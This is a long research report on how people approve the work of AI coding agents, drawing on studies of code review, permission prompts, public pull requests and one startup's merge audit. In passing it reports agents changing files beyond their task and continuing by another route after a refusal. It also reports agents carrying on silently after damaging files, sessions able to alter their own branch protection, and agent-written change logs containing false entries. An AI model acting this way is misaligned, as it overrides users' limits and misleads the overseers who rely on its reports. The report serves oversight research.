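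The result that favours labels comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*. They gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java programs containing faulty code from an early version of GitHub Copilot. Half of the participants were told that Copilot had written the code. Of the other 14, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised.

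The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% in the other group (p = 0.042). They also reported more effort, and the eye tracker recorded longer periods of fixed attention. The groups were small and Tang and colleagues compared them on many measures, so a result just below the usual 0.05 threshold could easily be due to chance. But the informed group did better on eight of the 12 bugs and worse on only one, which makes the result a little more believable.

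These findings don't necessarily conflict. Tang's participants had up to 20 minutes per task and were looking for bugs to repair, so knowing that Copilot wrote the code could help them decide where to search. Some said they would check the logic of AI-written code more closely than its syntax. Someone who only has to accept or reject a suggestion has less opportunity to use that knowledge. An organisation still needs the label to find AI-written changes later, but it shouldn't rely on the label to make reviewers more careful.

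### Having to justify a decision

One argument for asking approvers to record their reasons is that people decide more carefully when they expect to explain themselves. Psychologists tested versions of this idea on users of automated equipment long before coding agents existed.

They were concerned with automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't report it. For example, Ada's colleague might overlook a fault in the rate limiter because every test had passed. In a commission error, a person follows the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The colleague might accept a review agent's approval even though the traffic figures showed the limit was too low.

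The results on accountability are mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly airline-style scenarios in which they could make either kind of error.

Making the pilots accountable in the experiment did not significantly change their performance. A later analysis of the same data identified the pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance. Any difference between them and the others is weaker evidence, because a conscientious pilot may both check more and feel more accountable.

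In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) used accountability as a remedy in studies of two groups of people. They report an improvement among people who perceived themselves as accountable. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability can improve performance, along with earlier experiments by Tetlock in which accountability reduced certain biases and encouraged more complex thinking. But much of the older research concerned people dealing with other people, and Wilkins finds surprisingly little on how accountability works with modern technology.

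These results may differ because telling people they are accountable doesn't always make them feel accountable. The pilots may also have felt responsible already, so the experiment added little to that feeling. Either explanation would weaken the case for a compulsory reason box. Asking reviewers about a sample of their reasons might have more effect, but that is a guess based on research on other tasks.

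Writing a reason could also help the writer notice a mistake. Ada's colleague might start to write that no customer goes above 60 orders a minute, then realize that the figures leave out Christmas. This could happen even if nobody read the reason, so an experiment would have to test this effect separately from the effect of expecting to be questioned.

None of the studies described here required people to write a reason before approving AI-written code and then measured how many defects they caught. The Microsoft experiment comes closest, though it wasn't designed to test this. Comments were optional at first, but some engineers left none even on code with planted bugs, so Butler and colleagues required at least one comment from later participants. This affected 804 of the 1,788 reviews. The researchers didn't assign the requirement at random, and they measured ratings and the number of comments,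 not the defects found. A comment on one line is also different from a reason for accepting the whole change.

A proper test would randomly assign reviewers to approve with a click, write their own reason first, or adopt a reason drafted by an agent. All of them would see the same changes, a few with planted defects. The researchers would count the defective changes approved and the good changes refused, and measure the time taken. To detect a drop from 30% to 20% in the share of defective changes approved when reviewers write a reason, each group would need about 290 defective changes, by the earlier formula. With one change in ten defective, each group would have to review about 2,900 changes, or roughly five months of merges at Bashi AI's October rate.

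## What developers say about approving agent work

None of these experiments followed people through months of ordinary work, when approvals compete with their other tasks. Researchers have mostly studied everyday approval habits by asking developers about them. Three studies from October and November 2026 asked about pull requests, permission requests, and how carefully the same people handle each.

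### More evidence for AI-written changes

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

| What reviewers said | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Their initial trust is high or very high | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are usually enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
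| Their own reasoning through all critical cases is usually enough | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They block approval if a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They approve and document the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Unclear ownership makes them stop and ask for more | 14.6% | 29.3% |

When Rahman and colleagues asked directly, 61.1% said they need more evidence for AI-written changes, 27.6% about the same, and 11.3% less.

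The question about doubt concerned a part of a change that was probably fine but that the reviewer couldn't verify in time. Ada's colleague had a similar problem when the Christmas figures were missing, and approved the rate limit with a note about the gap. Only one reviewer in 18 would usually approve an AI-written change with such a note. Blocking a change is safer for the code, but it isn't always the better decision. Here it would have left the shop without a rate limit until Christmas.

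Half of reviewers (50.2%) used the same standard of "enough" for AI-written and human-written changes, and missing or weak tests made reviewers stop about equally often for both. Reviewers also reported a similar number of checks for each, but chose different ones. For AI-written changes, more of them rewrote part of the logic to see whether it held up (20.5% against 11.1%), and fewer asked for clarification (50.0% against 70.9%). Clarification may be less useful when the person who prompted the agent can't explain the code either.

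In response to an open question, 158 of 225 people said AI-written changes were harder to approve. Their most common reason (40.5%) was that the agent doesn't know enough about the project. About three in ten mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and a similar share missed having an accountable author to talk to.

Naming an owner for the change doesn't seem to solve that last problem. Reviewers were no more likely to want a named maintenance owner for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. But the share who wanted a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" rose from 16.3% for human-written changes to 33.9% for AI-written ones. A record that only lists Ada as the owner would leave out whether she can explain and maintain the change.

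### Generated evidence and validated evidence

Reviewers said they run or inspect tests more often for AI-written changes (65.0% against 52.1%), but fewer of them accept tests as enough reason to approve those changes. Rahman and colleagues explain this by distinguishing evidence that an agent generated from evidence that a person validated. An agent's test may pass because it omits the behaviour that matters, or because it repeats a wrong assumption in the code. To validate the test, someone has to check independently that it expects the right result.

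Suppose Ada meant 100 orders a minute for the whole shop, but the agent interpreted the limit as 100 per customer. It writes the limiter that way, along with a test that sends 101 orders from one customer and checks that the shop refuses the last one. The test passes every time, but a colleague who compares it with Ada's request could see that it tests the wrong rule.

A log can come from a trustworthy source even if the test expects the wrong result. Under the grading scheme that de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose, a log from a protected machine ranks high. It would be good evidence that the agent's test passed, but it wouldn't show whether the test matches what Ada meant. An evidence record therefore needs the test log, the name of whoever checked what the test expects, and a link to the requirement they compared it with.

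Rahman and colleagues suggest that whoever submits an AI-written change should state which parts an agent generated, which claims they checked personally, and what remains uncertain. For a routine change, a short summary could be enough. They haven't tested whether this improves decisions. The survey also doesn't show that agents write worse tests than people do. The link to the requirement matters more than a "validated" label, because a person can tick that box without checking anything.

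### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected developers' accounts of it in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then based a survey on recurring answers. 115 other practitioners completed the survey, and 107 of them answered the questions about permission requests.

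Interviewees gave several reasons for repeatedly approving requests. One worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar, and also said there were too many to go through. Another complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of using an agent to save time. Deadlines made this worse, and one person described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours.

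Another interviewee called the process exhausting but still read the requests and decided on each one. Fatigue can therefore mean either that people are tired of reading requests or that they have stopped reading them. A team that looks only for careless approvals would miss the people who are tired but still reading, and who may be the next to stop.

In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Still, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it fails when a harmful request looks familiar, like the invoice file with the ordinary name in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

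Usage records also suggest that people rely less on individual approvals as they gain experience. New Claude Code users let the agent run without them in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and experienced users do so more often. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users also interrupt the agent more. Some may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

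Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. A developer who approves 50 test commands in a week may trust them, or may have been in a hurry. Clicks alone don't show which, so a tool that learns from them should ask the developer before turning the habit into a standing rule.

### Inside the permissions, outside the task

Some interviewees gave an agent permission to act and then found that it had done more than they wanted. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission and found that it had created extra files and edited the README. The agents had used only the access they were given, so a check of their permissions would have found nothing wrong.

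Ada could have the same trouble if her agent had access to the whole ordering service. It might tidy up the code that calculates discounts while adding the rate limit. Her colleague could spot this by comparing the diff's list of changed files with the ticket, and should ask why a rate limit needs a change to that code.

Developers seem to step in more often because an agent misunderstood or exceeded its task than because it was about to do something dangerous. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers said they step in because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they requested. Only 34% cited a risky or destructive command the agent was about to run.

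Refusals can be unclear too. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, and the agent carried on by another route. Users sometimes want this, for instance when the agent can finish the task without a sensitive file. But sometimes they object to the whole approach, and a plain "no" doesn't make that clear. A recorded reason for a refusal should therefore make clear whether the refusal covers one action or anything with the same aim.

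### Careful with code, less careful with actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* is the only one of the three studies that asked the same people about both kinds of approval. In August and September 2026, the researchers surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked the developers how much agent-written code they reviewed carefully and how often they approved seven types of action without close review. These included reading secret files, using the internet or outside tools, changing production settings, and running destructive commands.

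Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 65 of the 97 other developers (67%). A difference this small could easily be chance, but a relationship between reviewing code and approving actions can't be ruled out. The careful reviewers' odds of often approving actions without close review could plausibly be anywhere from 59% lower to 42% higher than the others'.

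The 61% also sounds worse than it is, because it includes developers who reported only one of the seven types of action. By type, the share of all respondents ranged from 21% for secret files to 36% for the internet and outside tools. The researchers accept that a quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action. But that doesn't seem to justify one developer in five often letting an agent read files with passwords or other secrets without a close look.

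Developers who inspect diffs were less likely to quickly approve four of the riskier types of agent action, including those involving secret files and destructive commands. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. People who read diffs may also be more careful in general, and a survey can't separate these explanations.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action quickly, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents presumably doesn't make people careless, but a company can't count on a talk about past incidents to fix its approvals.

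Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work, such as testing or security, explained only 2.1%. If a company lets individual developers set permissions, how closely an action is checked will depend largely on which developer is using the agent. The study therefore advises teams to agree on which actions agents can take without approval.

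### What each approval needs to show

The three studies used different questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But the responses suggest that people want different evidence when approving an action than when approving code.

Developers deciding whether to approve an agent's action want to know how much it can affect and what could go wrong. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% were more likely to grant permission in an isolated environment, 81.3% were more likely to grant it when the access had clear limits, and 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files. Several interviewees also cared whether they could undo the result, and Salerno and colleagues suggest showing this in the permission request. Code reviewers wanted to reason through the critical cases, see that the change suited the project, and know that somebody could maintain it.

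The difference makes sense because a reviewer can return to the diff tomorrow, but someone who approves an action has to predict its effect and may find no trace of it later. If Ada's agent asks to send 150 trial orders, she needs to know which server will receive them, whether the warehouse will treat them as real, and how to cancel them. To approve the limiter's code, her colleague needs to know what happens when two orders arrive at the same instant. A record with the same fields for both decisions would omit something important about one of them.

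Whether they are granting a request or reviewing code, people want to see that the agent did what they asked. In Salerno and colleagues' study, 67.3% of respondents were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. Rahman and colleagues' reviewers had a similar worry about code that didn't fit the project. The original instruction is therefore useful evidence for both decisions.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of developers wanted lasting information or audit logs of what an agent had done, but only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said they log or audit agent actions. Part of this gap may come from tools that make logging difficult, but it also takes much less effort to say in a survey that you want a log than to read one at work. Among Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 42.1% sometimes skip or cut short their reading of the agent's displayed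 reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. Logs will probably be more useful for investigating particular problems than for daily reading.

### How far to trust the answers

All three samples consist of people the researchers could reach who chose to answer. Rahman and colleagues drew mainly on open-source developers with public email addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn. They had about 3,900 addresses and received 261 responses, so if they emailed every address, fewer than 7% replied. People with strong views about AI-written code may have been more willing to take part. Salerno and colleagues relied on professional contacts and social media.

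*From Delegation to Action Approval* offered $6 per valid response, which gave people a reason to submit rushed or machine-written answers. The researchers received 583 submissions and kept 203. They excluded 251 because people had finished suspiciously fast, and five because the respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. One excluded submission contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". The strict screening may have removed some honest people who read quickly, and it may have missed some machine-written answers.

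Rahman and colleagues asked about human-written changes first, with the same question about AI-written changes on the same page. This layout prompts people to think about the difference, and may also have made it look larger. That could help explain why reviewers say they hold AI-written code to a much higher standard, when an AI label had no clear effect on decisions in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

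People also can't report everything they do. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Afterwards, 20 of the 32 said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. But the group looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% when it was complex. Their eyes moved across both kinds of code in similar steps, which the researchers take to mean that they reviewed the labelled code no more thoroughly.

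The participants weren't necessarily wrong about themselves, since someone can apply the same criteria and still take longer. They may not have noticed the extra time. Khojah and colleagues planted faults but didn't measure whether anyone found them, so it's unclear whether the longer look helped. But 14 participants used the prompt printed above the labelled code, either as a requirement to check against or as background.

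Usage figures have the opposite weakness, since they show what people did but not why. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The company takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but careful readers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. A plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does. The figures leave out actions that never reach a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, and Anthropic considers many of these rules broad enough to allow almost anything.

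Anthropic commissioned a more telling test, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. The testers may well have been less careful than developers at work, since they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to promote its automatic check. Still, the refusal rate is far below the 76.6% of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey who say they look more closely at risky requests.

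A company can compare what its developers say about approving agent work with what they do. If its logs record when each request appeared and when somebody answered, the company can count the risky requests that people approved within a second or two, then ask those people why.

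## What public repositories show about approvals and reasons

Public repositories let researchers see what people did with agent-written changes without asking them. GitHub keeps a dated list of each pull request's events, including commits, reviews, comments and the final merge or closure. Researchers use these events to work out who accepted or refused a change, and why.

### Rebuilding a decision from events

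Most of this research uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by coding agents. The full dataset covers about 930,000 pull requests (Russo, 2026, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*). Researchers usually use a curated subset of about 33,600, opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars (a star is roughly a bookmark). Five of the studies below draw on AIDev, so any agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

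In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan put each pull request's events in time order. They counted whoever made the first commit as the initiator and whoever merged the pull request as the approver. A program classified each account as human or agent using GitHub's account type or words such as "bot" and "devin" in the account's name. They dropped pull requests whose data contained no commit, or neither a merge nor a closure, which left 29,585.

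If the agent committed to pull request 412 under Ada's login, this method would treat Ada as the initiator. It would also treat her as the approver, because her account executed the merge. The colleague who approved the change would have neither role, although the history would still contain the review.

The events GitHub records don't show how carefully anyone read the code. If a colleague reads the diff and approves it in a meeting, GitHub has no record of the approval. Researchers can't tell whether a project required an approval, because GitHub shows those settings only to people with administrator access.

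### Who started the work and who merged it

Chung and Hassan sorted the histories into six types, according to whether a human or an agent started the work and whether a human, an agent or nobody merged it. Agents started at least 96% of pull requests with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while humans started at least 95.6% with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code.

The second figure probably reflects whose account opened the pull request more than who did the work. Russo points out that Codex and Claude Code open pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them. AIDev includes these pull requests because it attributes them to an agent, so an agent may well have written many of the "human-started" changes.

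Accounts that the program classified as agents executed only 54 merges, or 0.24% of the total, and agents had started the work in 14 of those. A person had reviewed 33 of the 54 beforehand. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a team may still have authorised them by telling GitHub to merge automatically once the tests passed, or by waiving a rule for one change. Chung and Hassan therefore treat 21 of 29,585 (0.07%) as an upper limit on merges that agents authorised by themselves.

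That limit holds only if agents merge through accounts that look automated, because the program counts a merge made through a person's login as human. Manji found at Bashi AI that even with transcripts, researchers can show that an agent issued an approval command but not who decided that it should. The study shows that automated accounts rarely execute merges, which is weaker evidence of human control than the 0.07% suggests.

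The collection process cut off pull request histories after 30 events, which is the main reason 42% of Copilot's pull requests had no recorded ending and were left out. Those pull requests were busier, and probably had more back and forth between reviewers and the agent.

### Why merge rates say little about quality

Researchers often compare coding agents by the share of their pull requests that projects merge. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examines what that share means. The team started with 11,048 closed pull requests from AIDev, all in repositories with at least 500 stars. They removed those that only bots had reviewed, which left 9,799, and sampled 717 to inspect by hand. Two people classified each one independently.

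| Outcome | What the record showed | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected (353) | The agent's change clearly failed | 126 (35.7%) |
| | The cause lay in the workflow | 110 (31.2%) |
| | No observable reason | 117 (33.1%) |
| Merged (364) | No visible revision after feedback, and no commits from a reviewer | 288 (79.1%) |
| | The agent revised the change after feedback | 28 (7.7%) |
| | A reviewer added commits | 28 (7.7%) |
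| | Unclear | 20 (5.5%) |

Clear failures included failed tests and reviewer comments saying that the change didn't work. Workflow causes included duplicates, inactivity, and changes that a later one had replaced. Where there was no observable reason, somebody had often closed the pull request without a comment.

Agent failures could therefore account for anywhere from 36% of the rejections, if none of the unexplained cases were failures, to 69%, if all of them were. The range would be much narrower if whoever closed each pull request had written a sentence explaining why.

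Merge rates can also rank agents misleadingly. Among the 9,799 pull requests, projects rejected 46% of Devin's and 29% of Codex's, so Devin looks much worse. But in the sample, only 24% of Devin's rejections were clear failures, compared with 48% of Codex's. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how often each agent clearly failed:

- Devin: 0.46 × 0.24 ≈ 11% of its pull requests
- Codex: 0.29 × 0.48 ≈ 14% of its pull requests

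The unexplained rejections could easily reverse this small difference, so the data, including the merge rates, don't show which agent's code failed more often.

A merge isn't clear evidence of an agent's ability either. In one of the Copilot cases, a reviewer fixed the change with further commits before merging it, but the merge would still count fully toward Copilot's merge rate. In 15.4% of the merges, reviewers visibly either made such fixes or gave feedback that the agent acted on.

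Peralta and colleagues call the 9,799 pull requests "human-reviewed" and meant to exclude any without human comments, but some of the unexplained rejections closed with no comments at all. They also looked for reasons only in the rejections. For merges, they recorded the kind of interaction, so the study doesn't show how many approvals came with a reason.

Merge rates also depend on who is able to merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that five repositories merged 41% of agent pull requests, nearly all of them from Devin, and 80% of human ones. Once someone other than the author had approved a change, the rates were almost the same (95% and 96%). Without a recorded approval from someone else, projects merged 61% of human changes, usually because the author merged them, but only 12% of agent changes. If these human changes had merged at the agents' rate, the overall human rate would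 have been about 57%, so the higher merge rate for unapproved human changes explains more than half of the gap. At least twice in one project, the same code deletion merged under a human author but stalled at approval under a bot account.

The project itself matters as well. Russo compared agent and human pull requests in the same 280 repositories, and separated the variation in how long they took to close or merge into two parts. Some repositories are slower than others (the variance between repositories, τ²), and waits also differ within each repository (σ²). The share of the variation that lies between repositories is

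τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

For agent pull requests this gives 1.09 ÷ (1.09 + 2.53) = 0.30, and for human ones 0.62 ÷ (0.62 + 3.00) = 0.17. For rejection, the shares are 0.27 for agents and 0.13 for humans. Knowing the repository therefore helps more in predicting the outcome of an agent's pull request than of a human's. Most repositories in the study received pull requests from only one agent, so an agent with a high merge rate may have worked in projects that readily merge pull requests.

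### Merged within two minutes

Russo also found that projects merged 9.6% of agent pull requests within two minutes of opening with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. Two minutes is too short to judge most changes from scratch, but the person who launched the agent may have read the code before the pull request opened. That person was often an owner or member of the repository, a group that launched 44% of the agent pull requests but wrote only 28% of the human ones.

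In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests. Another 22.7% had reviews only by other agents, and 15.9% had some human participation.

Duma and colleagues also compared agent and human pull requests within the same repositories, and found human participation in 30.1% of the agent ones and 30.8% of the human ones. The low overall figure therefore seems to come largely from the projects where agents work, rather than from people neglecting agents' code in particular. Many of these projects may record little review of anyone's code.

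These counts can be wrong in both directions. The study treats a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even though somebody may have approved it without writing anything. It also counts "thanks" as human review. In the shared repositories, 26% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on human pull requests. An instruction shows that a person was involved, but not that they had assessed the change.

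### Whether the person who launched the agent counts

The results depend heavily on whose account opened the pull request. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, counted merged pull requests that had received no comment or review from a person other than their creator:

| Who opened the merged pull request | No outside review or comment |
|---|---|
| A person, with an agent's help | 79.0% |
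| A person, with no agent identified | 19.8% |
| A bot account | 1.7% |

The gap between 79.0% and 1.7% is so large that it probably reflects how review was measured more than how people review. Suppose Ada reads every line her agent wrote and leaves a comment. Her comment counts as an outside review if the agent opened the pull request from its own account, but not if it used her login, because she is then the creator. Gao and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that people may use agents mainly for easy tasks, but they didn't check what the tasks were.

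Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, show how much this choice matters. In a separate sample of 2,860 public repositories, with data up to February 2026, they recorded who took part in the discussion of each merged change. The table gives the average across projects, so a small project counts as much as a large one.

| Who took part | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
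|---|---|---|
| No human reviewer | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who launched the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agent pull requests receive independent review less or more often than human ones depends on who counts as the author. If it is the person who launched the agent, 25.4% of agent pull requests had an independent review, compared with 48.0% of human ones. The agent figure rises to 65.5% if the agent counts as the author, because a review by the person who launched it then counts as independent.

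The lower figure is the better measure of separation of duties, but not all the other changes went unreviewed. A developer who reads an agent's code before merging it has reviewed it, even if a second person should have looked too.

### Changes since mid-2025

The AIDev studies may also be outdated. In newer data from Agarwal and colleagues, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human pull requests. The typical agent pull request took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026. Most of the increase in review seems to have come from people reviewing the work of agents they had launched. Reviews by anyone else rose only modestly.

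Projects seem to choose which agent changes to review. Projects that merge some agent changes without review skipped it for 69% of changes to tests but only 25% of bug fixes, probably because of how risky each kind of change looks. Skipping review of tests may be unwise, though, because a test that expects the wrong result can make faulty code look safe.

More frequent review isn't necessarily more careful. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This suggests extra effort, but it could also mean that the code needed more repair. The two findings are compatible, since a project could begin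 to review every agent change while its busiest reviewers become less attentive.

### Few written rules for agents

A stated policy might make these records easier to interpret. If a project required a second person to approve agents' changes, a missing approval would show that somebody had broken the rule. But Russo found a policy on agent contributions in only 7 of 316 repositories, while 169 had a file telling agents how to work in the project, such as which commands to run.

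Gao and colleagues found guidance on agents in 19 of 145 repositories. They had first searched for files that mention agents, so the share across all projects is presumably lower. Most of the guidance covered how contributors should use AI tools or disclose that they had used them. Disclosure helps researchers identify agent-written changes later, but it doesn't record why a maintainer accepted a change.

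### How far this applies to companies

All of this evidence comes from public projects, where maintainers may be volunteers who don't owe strangers an explanation for closing a pull request. In a company, the author and reviewer usually know each other and can discuss a change in chat or in person, so GitHub may contain even less of their reasoning. A company with an outside auditor may also require an approval for every merge, which would increase the number of recorded approvals without necessarily making reviews more careful.

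The percentages therefore may not carry over to companies, where the rates of real review could be higher or lower. The limits of the record also apply to companies that use GitHub, because they get the same kinds of event. But a company can check its own chat records and branch protection settings and ask the people involved, which researchers who download public data usually can't do.

### Reports of damaged files

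Pull request histories also leave out most of what people approved while the agent was working. If Ada allowed a command that deleted files outside the repository, pull request 412 would not show it. The closest public evidence of these approvals comes from people who reported that something went wrong.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents mishandling files from February 2024 to March 2026. About 70% were GitHub issues, and the rest came from sources such as social media, product forums and blogs. In 158 reports somebody had suffered confirmed harm, while the others demonstrated an attack or described a weakness. The team left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classified 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and checked its work.

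They concluded that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, approval was automatic, for example because the user had switched on a mode that allows every action without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically by showing a command but not the files it would affect. These add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both.

The 80 cases make up 28% of the reports, but this doesn't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because nobody counted the sessions that ended well. If people use automatic approval in half of all sessions, 28% is less than one would expect, but if they use it in 5%, it is far more. Users who read a prompt and refuse a harmful command also have little reason to post about it. Zhong and colleagues propose their own filesystem as a remedy, so they have some interest in showing that prompts fail.

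The reports are better evidence of what a prompt needs to show. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss or harm, such as lost personal files that had no backup or leaked passwords. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, so a user who relied on its messages would not have learned of the damage. Before an agent deletes anything, the prompt should therefore list the files and show whether the user can recover them.

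## Reviewing 786 merged changes after the fact at a startup

Manji reviewed the 786 pull requests that merged into Bashi AI's product repository between 21 July and 16 October 2026. He checked the company's settings, read its saved sessions and questioned its staff, which outside researchers can't do. The startup is building software that reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for lending funds. Prospective clients asked how it protects those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit and had to explain how every change had reached the product.

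Manji associates 657 of the pull requests (84%) with agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit label, and the other 428 came from an account that agents used for almost everything.

Manji directed most of those agents, had administrator rights over the repository, chose which incidents to describe, and wrote the paper with Claude's help. Many of the findings are awkward for the company, so the paper doesn't seem written to flatter it. But nobody else has rerun the analysis, which covers one repository and three people.

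### The rule and the accounts

The company's rule required a pull request for every change to the main branch and every release to production. Someone other than the author had to approve the pull request, and it had to pass a required check called "test". The rule did not cover merges between working branches, where agents often assembled a larger change before proposing it for the main branch.

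Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel and started each with a written brief. One session tracked the work and ran the merges, another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and others wrote code. The two engineers also reviewed pull requests and wrote code with agents.

None of the agents had a GitHub account of its own. Manji's sessions used Manji's login, which the study calls the lead account, and the engineers' sessions used the engineers' logins. The lead account could open, approve and merge pull requests and change branch protection, so a session using it could change the rules it was working under.

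Manji describes one pull request of typical size. It came from an engineer's account and changed 922 lines. Labels on its four commits credited an agent. After it passed the required check, the merge script brought the branch up to date, which added a commit. A person or an automated process approved that final revision, the check passed again, and the lead account merged the change about 40 seconds later. GitHub recorded the accounts, the revision, the check result and the times, but not who decided to approve or merge the change.

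### What the sources covered

GitHub's records covered the whole period. The transcripts, about 2,240 session files, could show which actions an agent had carried out, but they began only on 14 September. Claude Code keeps transcripts for 30 days by default, but users can change this period, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. If Manji had chosen a longer period in July, the transcripts from the first eight weeks would probably still exist. A company that expects an audit should lengthen the period before it starts work.

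The transcripts also came only from Manji's machine, so the study couldn't check whether agents had submitted the engineers' approvals.

Manji searched the transcripts for commands to approve or merge, then matched each command to the event that followed in GitHub's records. A hand check of 30 random matches found one mistake. The sample is small, but the matching seems accurate enough for the totals below.

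The history of the branch protection settings was harder to recover. Manji could read only the settings in force on 16 October because the company's GitHub plan did not include automated access to the audit log. Manji relied instead on the company's change log and on commands in the transcripts. Agents had helped write the change log, and it contained at least four false entries, so Manji used it only for dates and causes and took every pass or fail result from GitHub.

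The company's GitHub audit log may be a better source. It includes changes to protected branches and keeps 180 days of events, which in October would have covered the whole study, so the company could check Manji's account of the settings against it. According to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*, automated access requires the Enterprise Cloud plan, but an organisation's owner can also open the log in a browser and export it.

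### The retrospective test

For each merge, Manji's program asked whether the evidence the rule required had existed at the time:

1. Find the head revision, which is the last commit in the pull request.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that commit, submitted before the merge from an account other than the author's. It must be that reviewer's latest review before the merge, and nobody may have dismissed it.
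3. Collect every run of the required check on that commit that started before the merge, and take the one that started last.
4. Confirm that this run finished successfully before the merge.

A merge passes only if it has both the approval in step 2 and the successful run in step 4.

Suppose Ada's colleague approves commit bf02510 at ten, Ada corrects a spelling mistake at eleven, and the change merges at noon. The merge fails the test because the approval covers bf02510, not the new commit that the correction created. This is strict, but a program that reads only commit IDs can't distinguish a corrected spelling from a rewritten rate limiter. The merge would also fail if the code's tests passed only at half past twelve, because nobody could have relied on that result at noon.

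Merging each change into the main branch gave it a new commit ID. Kainan and Hershman had the same problem with their signed statements. Manji avoids it by testing the pull request's last commit instead of the commit created by the merge.

Testing only pull requests would miss any change made without one, so Manji compared the main branch's history with the list of merged pull requests. Seven commits had gone directly into the branch, all on 21 and 22 July, while the company was setting up the repository.

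The program needed about a thousand automated requests to GitHub to check all 786 pull requests, so a company could run it every week. The test is useful for finding merges that GitHub's enforcement missed, because every merge should pass where GitHub enforces the rule.

### Eight pull requests on 14 October

Agents had redesigned part of the product's interface in a stack of eight pull requests, each building on the one below. Only the bottom one, pull request 1337, targeted the main branch. Each of the other seven targeted the branch of the pull request below it.

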